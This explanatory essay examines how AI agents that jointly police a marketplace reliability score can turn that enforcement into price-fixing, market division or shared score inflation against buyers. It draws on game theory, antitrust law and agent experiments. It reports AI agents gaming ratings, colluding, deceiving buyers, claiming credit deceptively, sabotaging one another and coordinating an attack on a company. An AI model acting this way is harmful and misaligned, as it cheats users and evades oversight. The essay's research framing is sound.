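# When AI agents' self-governance of a shared metric becomes collusion against users

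## What a shared metric is, and how agents can protect or abuse it

A shared metric is a measure by which people judge many competing agents, such as a marketplace ranking or a reliability score. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, and businesses have begun to let them buy, sell and compete. An agent that competes under a shared metric has a reason to raise its own score by whatever means is easiest. If all the agents do this, the metric becomes little use for judging them, so they may do better to agree on restraint, watch one another, and punish whoever breaks the agreement. But competitors who can do all of that can also raise prices together. People in the same trade have done both, sometimes in the same agreement, and US courts have had to distinguish the two under antitrust law, which protects competition, since 1890.

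Suppose five AI agents sell refurbished laptops on an online marketplace, each for a different business. Buyers can't inspect a laptop before paying, so the marketplace publishes a reliability score for each seller and lists sellers from the highest score to the lowest. The score combines how many orders arrive on time, how many laptops come back as faulty, and how buyers rate the sale. Buyers trust the score, and most buy from a seller at or near the top.

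An agent can raise its score honestly by testing its laptops better. It can also *game* the score, which means raising it without making the laptops or the service more reliable. It could order from itself through accounts it controls and leave glowing ratings. It could cancel orders that are about to run late so that they never count as late, which leaves the buyer without a laptop. It could make faulty laptops awkward to return, or ask for ratings only from buyers who already seem pleased. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) counts such selective requests as an attack on a rating system, alongside false reviews, even though they involve no false statement.

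The laptop sellers are invented, but the same incentive arises in other settings. In federated learning, several organisations train one AI model together without sharing their private data. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, point out that the participants' rewards and reputations depend on shared metrics, while their internal work stays hidden from one another. They distinguish the metric, which a central server computes from a limited set of tests, from welfare, which is how well the model serves the population it is meant for. Participants are rewarded based on the metric. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects similar trouble if AI companies train agents in groups and reward each for its apparent share of the work. Agents would then have reason to claim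 credit deceptively, or to obscure what they did so that others could not take credit for it.

### The score as a commons

Suppose the fourth-placed seller fakes its way to first. It keeps all the extra sales. Some buyers then get worse laptops than they had reason to expect, and a few of them stop trusting the score for all five sellers, not only the one that cheated. If the loss of trust hurts all five equally, the cheat bears about a fifth of the harm.

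This makes the informativeness of the score a *commons*, a resource that many parties depend on and any of them can deplete. Unlike a fishing ground, the score stays informative however often buyers use it, and only gaming depletes it.

The economist George Akerlof's used-car example shows where the depletion leads. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) retells it, the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not. A buyer who cannot trust the seller's word may walk away even from a good car, and an honest seller who would like to reveal the truth has no way to make it believable. A working reliability score solves that problem for the laptop sellers, but they lose the solution if they game the score until it stops working. So they can have a real interest in restraint without any kindness towards buyers.

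The seller with the best laptops loses most when the score becomes uninformative, while the seller with the worst may prefer it that way. Any agreement among the five sellers has to account for this difference.

### Goodhart's law when many agents press on one measure

The general principle here is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its familiar form, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Goodhart's own 1975 wording, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) reproduces, was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

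This can happen in at least four ways, and the laptop score is open to each. Some of any high score is luck, so the top seller is usually a little worse than its score suggests (*regressional* Goodhart). A relationship that holds for ordinary scores may fail at extreme ones (*extremal*). Reliable sellers may happen to answer messages quickly, but installing instant automatic replies doesn't make a seller reliable (*causal*). Finally, a seller may study how the marketplace computes the score and deliberately work against it (*adversarial*), which is the case that matters most for gaming.

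*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a partial answer to how badly a measure can fail, using a very simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, where very large errors are extremely rare, Goodhart's law is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, huge errors are more common, and M and G are *negatively* correlated among the top values of M. On a large marketplace with errors like that, a buyer comparing only the best-scoring sellers would do better on average by picking the lower score. The model doesn't show that gaming produces such errors, but it seems plausible, since a few sellers who fake their scores without limit would crowd the top of the list.

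That model has no separate agents in it. Manheim adds them, so a group can wreck a measure even though no member could do so alone. In one of Manheim's toy models, each agent *i* pushes its own variable by an amount xᵢ, and its metric is simply xᵢ. Its real goal depends on the total of everyone's pushes, and is worth a + Σxᵢ when that total is at or below a threshold T, and a − Σxᵢ when it is above. Suppose there are five agents, each able to push by 2, with a = 10 and T = 7. When three of them push, the total is 6 and the goal is worth 16. When a fourth joins, the total is 8 and the goal drops to 2. Each pushing agent's own metric stays at 2 throughout, so the agents get no warning from their metrics.

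The comparison with the laptop sellers is loose, because even a few faked orders do buyers no good. Manheim's agents also cross the threshold by accident because they cannot see one another's variables, whereas the sellers might see it coming and carry on. (Manheim makes a similar remark about overfishing, where the fishing groups are typically selfish and the dynamics get more extreme.) The threshold does carry over, though. Buyers may tolerate some noise in a score for a long time and then abandon it quite suddenly, and a seller that considers only whether *its own* gaming would make them abandon it will usually conclude that it wouldn't.

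### Restraint, and three ways to abuse it

The marketplace that publishes the score is the obvious one to protect it, but it sees only what its records contain. Kim and colleagues assume the same limit in their analysis, where the designer observes the results of its tests but never what participants do on their own machines. Rival sellers may know better where to look, so there is a case for *self-governance*, in which the agents themselves make the rules, monitor compliance and punish violations.

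For the five sellers, this would take a rule, a way to detect breaches, and a penalty. The rule might be that no agent rates its own sales and that every return is recorded the same day. To detect breaches, the agents might place test orders with one another and share the results. As a penalty, the other four might stop referring customers they cannot serve to a seller that cheats. The agents could not enforce the rule without the test orders, and if there were no penalty, honest sellers would learn how much they were losing but have no way to deter the cheating. Manheim cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom for much the same conditions, that groups can limit the overuse of a common resource only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism.

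The penalty also has to be about the right size. Kim and colleagues derive one threshold below which sanctions fail to deter harmful gaming, and another above which they start to discourage harmless cooperation. Their evidence comes from simulations and a small image-classification experiment in which a central platform imposes the penalties, so it is suggestive at best for agents that punish each other.

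If the sellers succeed, they have a protective norm, a rule among agents that keeps the score informative for buyers by forbidding gaming. They also have a system for holding competitors to an agreement, and most of that system could be used to enforce agreements that have nothing to do with honesty.

The agents could change the rule to "no laptop under $400". Their test orders reveal prices as easily as late deliveries, and they could apply the same penalty to any seller that charges less. Or they could divide the market, with one agent selling only to students, another only to small offices, and so on, so that a buyer who seems to have five sellers to choose from really has one. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists both practices, along with bid rigging, as forms of collusion that human firms engage in and AI agents might learn.

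In the third abuse, which is closer to the norm itself, the sellers work together to mislead buyers about the score. They might all agree to keep battery failures out of the returns data. If each hides the same share, the ranking of the five stays accurate and buyers can still use it to find the best seller, but the scores mislead anyone deciding whether to buy a refurbished laptop at all. Joint deception can be more stable than individual gaming because no seller falls behind the others and has cause to complain.

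### What collusion means

Researchers who study groups of AI agents would call all three of these *collusion*, though they disagree about exactly what the word covers. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This is deliberately broader than the older definition in economics and law, which is secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. They broadened it because it is hard to say whether a simple trading program *intends* anything, and because existing law may not cover everything such a program does. The usual distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, may also blur for agents whose communication looks nothing like human talk.

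*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whether coordination is unwanted depends on who is judging it. Firms in a cartel believe they have solved a coordination problem, and wanted and unwanted coordination have much the same structure. One reader replied that secrecy distinguishes collusion from other cooperation. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), a study of malicious agents on social media and shopping platforms, also includes secrecy in its definition of collusion.

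Secrecy seems like the wrong test for whether the laptop sellers are colluding, because buyers would pay just as much if the sellers announced their price floor on the front page of the marketplace. People also don't reliably reserve the word "collusion" for secret coordination. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had set up an unintended message board during a cybersecurity test and coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. According to the discussion under the LessWrong post, an outside investigation found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans, but people kept calling it collusion.

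Harm to someone else is a better test of collusion than secrecy or intent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition, proposed by Foxabbott and colleagues in 2023, that requires neither secrecy nor intent. Let π and π′ be two ways the whole group might behave, and let U be how well a given party does. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if at least two colluders each do better under π′, so that U(π′) > U(π), and at least one victim does worse, so that U(π′) < U(π). It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria, meaning that no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

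Whether an agreement harms buyers depends on what it is compared with. Suppose five sellers stop gaming the score and, in the same agreement, add $40 to every price. Buyers may well be better off than when all five gamed the score, and still worse off than with an honest score and no price rise. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the sellers could have kept the score honest without the extra $40.

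The definition should also specify whose losses count. A more useful one is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of users or other outsiders, where *users* are the people who rely on the metric or buy from the agents and have no part in the agreement. Losing the chance to deceive those people does not count as a loss under this definition. Taken literally, the original formula would treat a plain ban on fake reviews as collusion by the other four sellers against the one that relied on them, which is surely not what anyone wants the word to mean.

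Rose and colleagues instead object that language models may not have coherent preferences, in which case nobody can fill in the formula's U for them. They let an outside party decide which actions are harmful. Under their definition, agents collude if they communicate, even just by observing one another's past actions, and then take harmful actions. Ideally they would also require that the communication *caused* the harm, so that removing a message would have prevented it. But an observer often cannot rerun events with a message missing, so they require only correlation.

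### The Sherman Act and the observer's problem

US law covers such agreements in section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The legal handbook chapter *Section 1 of the Sherman Act and the Per Se Rule* explains that the section applies to agreements between distinct actors, so it matters that the five agents work for five different businesses. Almost any agreement restrains trade a little, even one to form a partnership, and the Supreme Court long ago read the ban as covering only *unreasonable* restraints. Courts find a restraint unreasonable in one of two ways. Under the *per se rule*, some agreements are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), these include plain arrangements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, and no defence or justification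 is allowed. Criminal penalties run to $100 million for a corporation, or more where the gains or losses were larger, and to ten years in prison for an individual. Other agreements fall under the *rule of reason*. In *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018), the Supreme Court described this as a fact-specific assessment of market power, market structure and the restraint's actual effect on competition. A $400 price floor among the laptop sellers would fall under the per se rule, and their honest score would be no defence. A bare agreement against fake reviews would more likely be judged under the rule of reason.

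That division works once somebody knows what the agreement is, but this may be hard to tell from outside. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as one of three failures, alongside miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Anderson warns against focusing only on collusion, and describes Anthropic's Claude agents both sabotaging one another when given clashing goals in a shared codebase and forming illegal cartels in a simulated business contest.

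The laptop sellers might cooperate too little over the score and too much over prices at the same time. Someone watching the marketplace would see five agents exchange messages, place test orders with each other and cut off a seller that broke the group's rules. Prices might have risen by 10%. These observations fit a cartel as well as they fit a group of sellers who have started to test their laptops properly and police a score that buyers need. What evidence would show an observer whether the agents are harming users by coordinating too little or too much?

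## How one agreement can support another: a worked example

An observer can't tell from profits which agreement the sellers have made, because they can earn exactly the same amounts from an agreement to keep the score honest as from an agreement to fix prices.

### Two agreements with the same payoffs

We can make this precise with a *repeated game*, in which the same players face the same choice every round and can respond to what the others did earlier. Here each round is a month, in which each seller either games the score or refrains. If none of them games it, each earns 10 (in thousands of dollars, say). If all five game it, buyers lose trust and buy less, and each seller earns 6. A seller that games the score alone earns 14. A seller that refrains while the other four game it earns less than 6, because they push it down the list.

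Sellers who met only once would all game the score and end up with 6, although each would rather have 10. If they expect to meet again, they can promise restraint and threaten that if anyone breaks the promise, they will all game the score forever. The threat is credible because when all the others are gaming the score, a seller gains nothing by being the only honest one.

Whether the threat is *sufficient* depends on how much the sellers value later rounds. Let d, the discount factor, be what a dollar earned next round is worth today, somewhere between 0 and 1. A low d may reflect impatience, or a real chance that there will be no next round, for instance because a business is about to replace its agent. A breach earns the cheat an extra 14 − 10 = 4 now. From the next round on it costs 10 − 6 = 4 every round, and today's value of that loss is 4d + 4d² + 4d³ + …, which adds up to 4d/(1 −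 d). Restraint therefore holds when

4 ≤ 4d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 0.5.

Now suppose the same sellers agree on a price floor of $400. Each earns 10 if they all keep to it and 6 if they compete on price. A seller that undercuts the other four earns 14, and the others then compete on price forever. These payoffs are the same as before, so the cartel also holds when d ≥ 0.5. Only the buyers' gains per round are different.

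| | All five keep the agreement | All five break it |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller, under either agreement | 10 | 6 |
| Buyers together, if the agreement is not to game the score | 50 | 30 |
| Buyers together, if the agreement is a price floor | 30 | 50 |

An observer would have to find out how the buyers were doing to tell the protective norm from the cartel. Even perfect records of the sellers' profits and of every punishment wouldn't show the difference.

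The buyers' rows also show that the two kinds of breakdown differ. When the sellers stop gaming the score, the combined total for buyers and sellers rises from 60 to 100. When they fix prices, the total stays at 80, and 20 of it moves from buyers to sellers. (In a real cartel the total would usually fall too, because some people would go without a laptop.) Buyers gain if the sellers punish an undercutter with a price war, but lose if the sellers punish gaming with more gaming.

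The sellers could also agree to inflate their scores by the same amount. Suppose their honest scores out of 100 are 82, 78, 75, 70 and 61, and each hides enough faulty returns to add 10 points. The marketplace then shows 92, 88, 85, 80 and 71, in the same order as before. If buyers will pay about $5 more for each point of reliability, they overpay by about $50 a laptop. The sellers would have to police this agreement like the others, because the second-place seller could move into first by adding 15 points instead of 10, and the payoffs could easily be 10, 6 and 14 again.

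Anyone who checked only whether the top-ranked sellers were the most reliable would find nothing wrong. To detect the inflation, they would have to compare the scores with something the sellers don't control, such as independent tests of the laptops. Unlike the price floor, the pact also depends on secrecy, because buyers who knew about the extra 10 points could subtract them.

### Tying the price floor to the score

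The price floor is probably harder to keep than the agreement about the score, because a price cut attracts buyers at once, while fake ratings take time to lift a seller up the list. So suppose undercutting pays 17.5 instead of 14, with everything else unchanged. The gain from a breach is now 7.5, and the cartel needs 7.5 ≤ 4d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 0.652.

Suppose d is 0.6. Losing either agreement forever then costs a seller 4 × 0.6/0.4 = 6. That is 2 more than the 4 it could gain by gaming the score, so the score agreement holds. But it is 1.5 less than the 7.5 it could gain by undercutting, so the cartel collapses.

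The sellers can sustain the cartel by announcing that a breach of either agreement ends both. A seller that breaks one agreement then loses both, so it might as well break both. Doing so gains it 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 but loses it 6 + 6 = 12, so both agreements hold. The score agreement's penalty exists to protect buyers, but the 2 by which it exceeds the gain from a breach now covers the cartel's shortfall of 1.5 and helps the sellers collude against those buyers.

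Economists know this mechanism from firms that compete with one another in several markets at once, a situation they call *multimarket contact*. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identified the conditions under which such contact helps firms collude. *Multigame Contact and Cooperation*, by Montez, Roux and Thöni, draws on one of Bernheim and Whinston's results, that contact should make no difference when the games are scaled copies of each other. This applies to the laptop sellers' original payoffs. Each breach gains 4, so tying the agreements together gives 8 ≤ 8d/(1 − d), and the threshold is still 0.5.

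So one agreement can support the other only if it is easier to keep and has some punishment left over. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants AI agents to police their own metrics, because the more securely the sellers protect the score, the more punishment they have left over to support a cartel. But tying the agreements together helps the cartel only in a fairly narrow range, when d is between 0.590 and 0.652. Above that range, the cartel would hold without the tie. Between 0.5 and 0.590, the score agreement would survive alone but fail if the sellers tied it to the price floor, so sensible sellers would keep the two apart.

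The cartel can also support the score agreement. If gaming the score paid 17.5 and undercutting paid 14, the score agreement would be the weak one, and the sellers could truthfully say in their defence that they needed the cartel to keep the score honest. But on the table's numbers buyers would be no better off, since they get 50 + 30 = 80 when both agreements hold and 30 + 50 = 80 when neither does. In the earlier case, where the honest score needed no help, tying the agreements together lowers the buyers' total from 100 to 80.

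### Evidence from the laboratory

Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2024), in *Multigame Contact*, tested pooled punishment almost directly. Each subject played two prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Some subjects played both games with one partner, and others had a different partner for each. After every round there was a set chance of another, which plays the same role as d. Laferrière and colleagues calculated that cooperation was sustainable in the easy game if that chance was at least 0.11, and in the hard game if it was at least 0.52. Subjects with one partner could tie the games together, and then 0.38 was enough for both. At a chance of 0.5, cooperation in the hard game was therefore sustainable only if the games were tied together, as with the laptop cartel.

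Having a single partner did not raise cooperation overall. The subjects did tie the games together, as the theory predicts, but this made them more likely to cooperate in both games and less likely to cooperate in only one. If the laptop sellers behaved the same way, tying the agreements together would lead some groups to form a cartel and others to stop keeping the score honest.

Those subjects were playing abstract games, but *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?* (Suetens, 2008) studied joint research, a kind of cooperation that governments encourage. In the experiment, 114 students played as rival sellers in fixed, anonymous pairs. They set a price in each of 35 rounds, and every five rounds they chose how much to invest in research that would cut their costs. Some pairs could sign binding contracts on research spending, but none could communicate about prices.

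Suetens measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the *competitive benchmark*, the price that would result if each seller chose its best price for a single round, and 1 is the price that would maximise the pair's joint profit. When research cut only a seller's own costs, pairs averaged 0.49 in rounds covered by a contract, against 0.21 for pairs that never had the option of signing one. When research cut the rival's costs equally, the figures were 0.41 and 0.20. Pairs that could have signed a contract but had not stayed near the benchmark, at 0.12 in the first case and −0.03 in the second.

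Twenty pairs had contracts in some rounds but not in others, and they colluded more when they had one. This rules out fixed differences between pairs, such as some having more cooperative people, as the explanation, though a pair could still have become more cooperative on research and prices at the same time.

It is less clear that pooled punishment caused the effect. The research contracts were binding, so a student could punish an undercutter only by refusing the next contract or cutting prices in return. By the end of each five-round block, pairs that could have signed a contract but had not were pricing *lower* than pairs that had never been offered one, and Suetens suggests that they may have been punishing each other for failing to agree. But Suetens also ran a version in which 30 students changed partners every five rounds, so they could not punish a partner by refusing the next contract.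 Collusion was lower overall, but it was still higher under a contract than without one. Goodwill, or a contract's value as a signal, therefore probably explains part of the effect.

Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024) looked at goodwill more closely in *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, using eight versions of an experiment with 580 subjects in total. The subjects set prices in one market and then in a second. In some versions they could make a binding price agreement in the first market, as exporters sometimes legally can, but they could never discuss the second. Among subjects who changed partners every round, the agreement raised the share of second-market prices that were above the competitive level from 40% to 63%. The effect was strong in subjects who cared at least moderately about others' payoffs, but absent in those who cared almost only about their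 own. The effect was no longer significant when the agreements weren't binding, or when subjects faced a new rival in the second market.

These results are mildly reassuring about five sellers who meet every month. With three sellers in the market, only about one second-market price in ten was above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. Among pairs who stayed together throughout, high prices were common either way, at 71% without an agreement and 73% with one, so the agreement made little difference. But none of these treatments let a subject break a binding agreement and lose it, so they provide little evidence about pooled punishment.

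In an experiment that Hinloopen and colleagues describe, Normann and colleagues (2015) let firms buy their supplies as a group, which is legal, and found that this led to tacit collusion on selling prices only if the group could exclude members. Such a group could expel a firm for cutting its prices. The laptop sellers would have much the same power if they could refuse referrals to a rival.

### Evidence from research ventures

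Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely see an agreement on prices, so they have had to look for indirect evidence of one. The US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave them many cases to study. Firms that registered a joint research venture under the act got milder antitrust treatment, including being judged under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule.

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) examines how members' market shares changed in the 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999. If joint research lowers the members' costs, they can charge less and take sales from firms outside the venture. If they use the venture to collude, they raise prices and lose sales to those firms. A falling share is therefore a sign that collusion outweighs any savings.

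On average, joining a venture made no significant difference. Firms in ventures without direct competitors gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years. For ventures that included competitors, the result depended on how many rivals a firm met across all its ventures. Firms with small networks showed no significant change, while those with the largest lost 2.8 points. The authors put the danger level at about 18% of a firm's direct competitors. (Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors through research ventures in 1999.)

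Large research networks might lose market share because they are unwieldy, but this explanation is less likely given that medium and large networks of firms that did *not* compete gained share. A bigger problem for the laptop example is that the test works only if some sellers stay outside the agreement. If all five joined, nobody would be left to take their customers, and their market shares might not change.

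*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky 2022; first a 2009 working paper by Goeree and Helland) takes a different approach, using a change in US antitrust policy. In 1993 the Department of Justice made it easier for the first member of a cartel to confess and escape prosecution. That made collusion riskier, because any partner might confess, but it didn't change the value of joint research. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the policy change shouldn't have affected how many joined.

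After the change, the probability that a firm would join a venture fell by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in petroleum refining. These estimates depend heavily on how one defines the market, and for computers and semiconductors they range from 21% to 90%. Some innocent firms may also have stayed away because they feared suspicion. Still, the whole drop is hard to explain unless collusion was sometimes part of the attraction.

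These studies make it plausible that an honest agreement among competitors can raise prices, particularly when many of them join. They don't show that pooled punishment is the reason. Research partners also meet, exchange information and learn whom to trust, as the laptop sellers would, and any one of these might be enough to raise prices.

No published experiment seems to have let AI agents both govern a shared metric and set prices. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated marketplace, sellers have prices and reputations, but they have no say in the rule that defines a seller's reputation as the share of upvotes in its last ten votes. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) also gives sellers a finished rating system, in which they can back their claims with a warrant and lose points if a buyer successfully challenges it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026),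 AI merchants can list attributes their products lack, but the researchers designed a penalty that restrains them. An AI version of Suetens's experiment would let sellers in some markets write and enforce a rule against gaming the metric, and compare their prices with those in markets without such a rule.

Five AI sellers might be a good test of whether a second agreement can support a price-fixing agreement, because they seem to find it hard to fix prices on their own. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient language-model agents raised prices by 36% in groups of three, but only 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five.

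### What the model leaves out

The derivation shows which agreements *can* last, and there are many. At d = 0.6, the sellers could keep the score honest and compete on price, tie the two agreements together, or all game the score for ever. Each of these would be a Nash equilibrium. The payoffs don't determine which one the sellers will reach. That may depend on what they discuss, what they have done before, or which proposal comes first.

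The model also assumes that sellers recognise every breach and never punish an innocent seller. In practice, a run of glowing ratings might be fake or might reflect a good month. Suppose sellers catch every real breach, but each round also has a probability q of a false alarm that ends the agreement for ever. Sellers then value the agreement's future as if d were d(1 − q). At d = 0.6, the score agreement alone is sustainable if q is no more than about 17%, but the tied agreements fail if q exceeds about 1.7%. This gives buyers some protection, because gaming is harder to observe than prices, and tying the cartel to the score exposes it to the sellers' mistakes in policing the score.

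The sellers might not punish a breach for ever. After a breach each seller earns 6 a round, and all five could go back to 10 by forgiving the cheat. A seller that expects to be forgiven has little to fear. But the punishment doesn't have to be permanent. At d = 0.6, three rounds of gaming are enough to deter a breach of the score agreement, since 4 × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) is about 4.7. The tied agreements need seven rounds, so the sellers would have to hold off forgiving for more than twice as long.

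Finally, the five sellers never face a newcomer. Replacing even one member can disrupt a cartel. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) took three markets in which two AI firms were already colluding and ran each for ten more periods. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods when both firms remained, but in only 9 of 30 when a new agent replaced one of them. Buyers didn't benefit, because the new agents started with prices higher than the cartel's.

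A sixth laptop seller that joined neither agreement could charge $350 and take customers from the other five. Established firms may try to prevent such entry by agreement. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) extends Bernheim and Whinston's model to let firms enter and leave markets, and shows that they can collude by staying out of one another's markets. If the five laptop sellers controlled who received a reliability score, they could also accuse the newcomer of gaming the metric and refuse it a score. Few buyers would risk $350 on a seller without one.

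## AI agents that restrained themselves, and a contest they designed

All of this assumes that AI agents can keep an agreement. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models share something they can use up, such as the fish in a lake. The agents face much the same temptation as the laptop sellers, but the experiments usually don't include users. The agents that hold back are also the ones that benefit, so a good result shows that agents can restrain themselves, but not whether they would do it for anyone else.

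### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later studies build on. Five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the agents take 10 tons each from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so they can repeat this indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the lake has 80 tons the next month and 40 the month after, less than the 60 they have been catching.

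A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o succeeded most often, in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Most models never succeeded, and the smaller ones used up the resource in the first month.

The failures seem to have come more from poor foresight than from greed. When a model had to choose an amount on its own, it picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The resource lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included one added sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four best models, overuse rose by 22%.

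GovSim's agents could see every catch, so they had the monitoring that a protective norm needs, but they could penalize each other only by complaining. Piatti and colleagues tested how well complaints worked by adding, after three months, a newcomer whose only aim was its own profit. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the other four agents persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches.

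More recently, Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put eight later models in the same fishery and let them make binding rules. An agent could propose a law written as a short computer program. Software tested the law on a copy of the simulation, the agents voted, and a law that won a majority then ran automatically every round. Laws could cap catches, fine agents, move resources between them or expel a member.

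When the lake could feed all five agents, self-government raised the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving from 52.5% to 75%. The evidence for this is moderate. Of 40 matched pairs of runs, 12 succeeded only with self-government and 3 only without it, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. Nearly every group failed, with or without the power to make laws, when the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents.

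On the shrinking lake, the agents proposed laws to expel a member, which might have saved the group, but voted them down. Across all the lakes, they passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of proposed expulsions when the software's preview named the agent who would be expelled. Expulsion here was meant to leave fewer agents to feed, so these votes are only a loose guide to how agents would treat one that cheated.

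Rehm then tested one law, varying only the timing of the expulsion and what the ballot showed. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would leave at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion waited for a later crisis and the preview showed no effects. A difference remained even when voters could read the whole program. If the laptop sellers voted like this, a rule shutting out newcomers might pass easily, provided somebody drafted it as a general condition before any newcomer arrived.

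### What happens without rules

In other experiments from 2026, the agents could not talk or make rules. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three small commercial models write strategies for groups of up to 256 players. Each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

One of their tests was a public goods game. Each player has one unit, which it can keep or contribute, and the game doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among the players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a player who contributes its unit gets back only 0.5 from that contribution in a group of 4, and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

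Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each told an AI assistant to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy others whose assistants earned more. Each outcome was scored from 0%, the worst possible total payoff, to 100%, the best. In the public goods game, groups of 4 settled at 65% and groups of 64 at 4%. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, the figures were 91% and 15%. Selfish assistants took over in the large groups. Small groups probably did better in part because some of them, by chance, contained only public-spirited assistants, which earned enough that other users copied their users' choice.

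This is a reason to doubt that restraint will appear by itself on a big marketplace. With a thousand laptop sellers instead of five, a seller that cheated would bear almost none of the harm it did to the score.

Small groups can also fail. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent produced electricity by day, needed more at night, and could draw the difference from the reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could leave less for the whole group. The agents could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals.

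When the reserve could refill as fast as the agents needed to draw on it, they kept it healthy. In the scarcest condition, they needed a combined 11 kilowatt-hours a round, but the reserve could replace at most 9.17. Each agent was short by less than half a kilowatt-hour of its night-time demand of 10, and could switch off some of that demand. The agents still effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Most of the cost came in the second half, when the same agents had to fall back on the public grid.

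Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that the reserve could have lasted despite the scarcity if one planner had acted for all four agents, or if four entirely selfish agents had each valued service in the next round at 0.95 of service now. (This fraction is the same quantity as d in the laptop sellers' game.) At 0.90, selfish agents would have drained the reserve. The language models' results were close to those of selfish agents with a value between 0.90 and 0.92, although poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern.

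No version of the energy experiment lets the agents make rules, so the experiment can't show that rules would have saved the reserve. A cruder example has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

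The evidence is mixed on whether more careful reasoning would solve the problem. In Rehm's shrinking lake, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. With the energy reserve, it helped Google's Gemini a great deal but didn't help OpenAI's GPT or xAI's Grok. In the public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), some ordinary language models contributed about 90% of what they had, while OpenAI's reasoning models averaged about 40%. Longer reasoning may help an agent see more clearly why the group should protect a resource, but also why the agent itself should leave that to the others.

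### Punishment, and who is in the group

Punishment has a clearer effect. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model called Avalon-M1-Mini to work in organisations of up to nine copies of itself, all of which received the same reward for the group's result. At ten points during training, they tested the model on cooperation games it had not trained on. At every point, the agents contributed 94–97% of what they had in a public goods game with a punishment stage. Without that stage, contributions rose to 81%, collapsed to 31% and recovered only to about half. From the collapse onwards, no agent contributed anything in the last round in 71% of the runs.

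This is good evidence that AI agents can keep to a norm when they have a way to enforce it, and that a shared reward in training is a poor substitute for enforcement. The model's agents also behaved well in a fishery game, where they asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota and the stock never collapsed. But they were given the quota, whereas GovSim's agents had to work it out.

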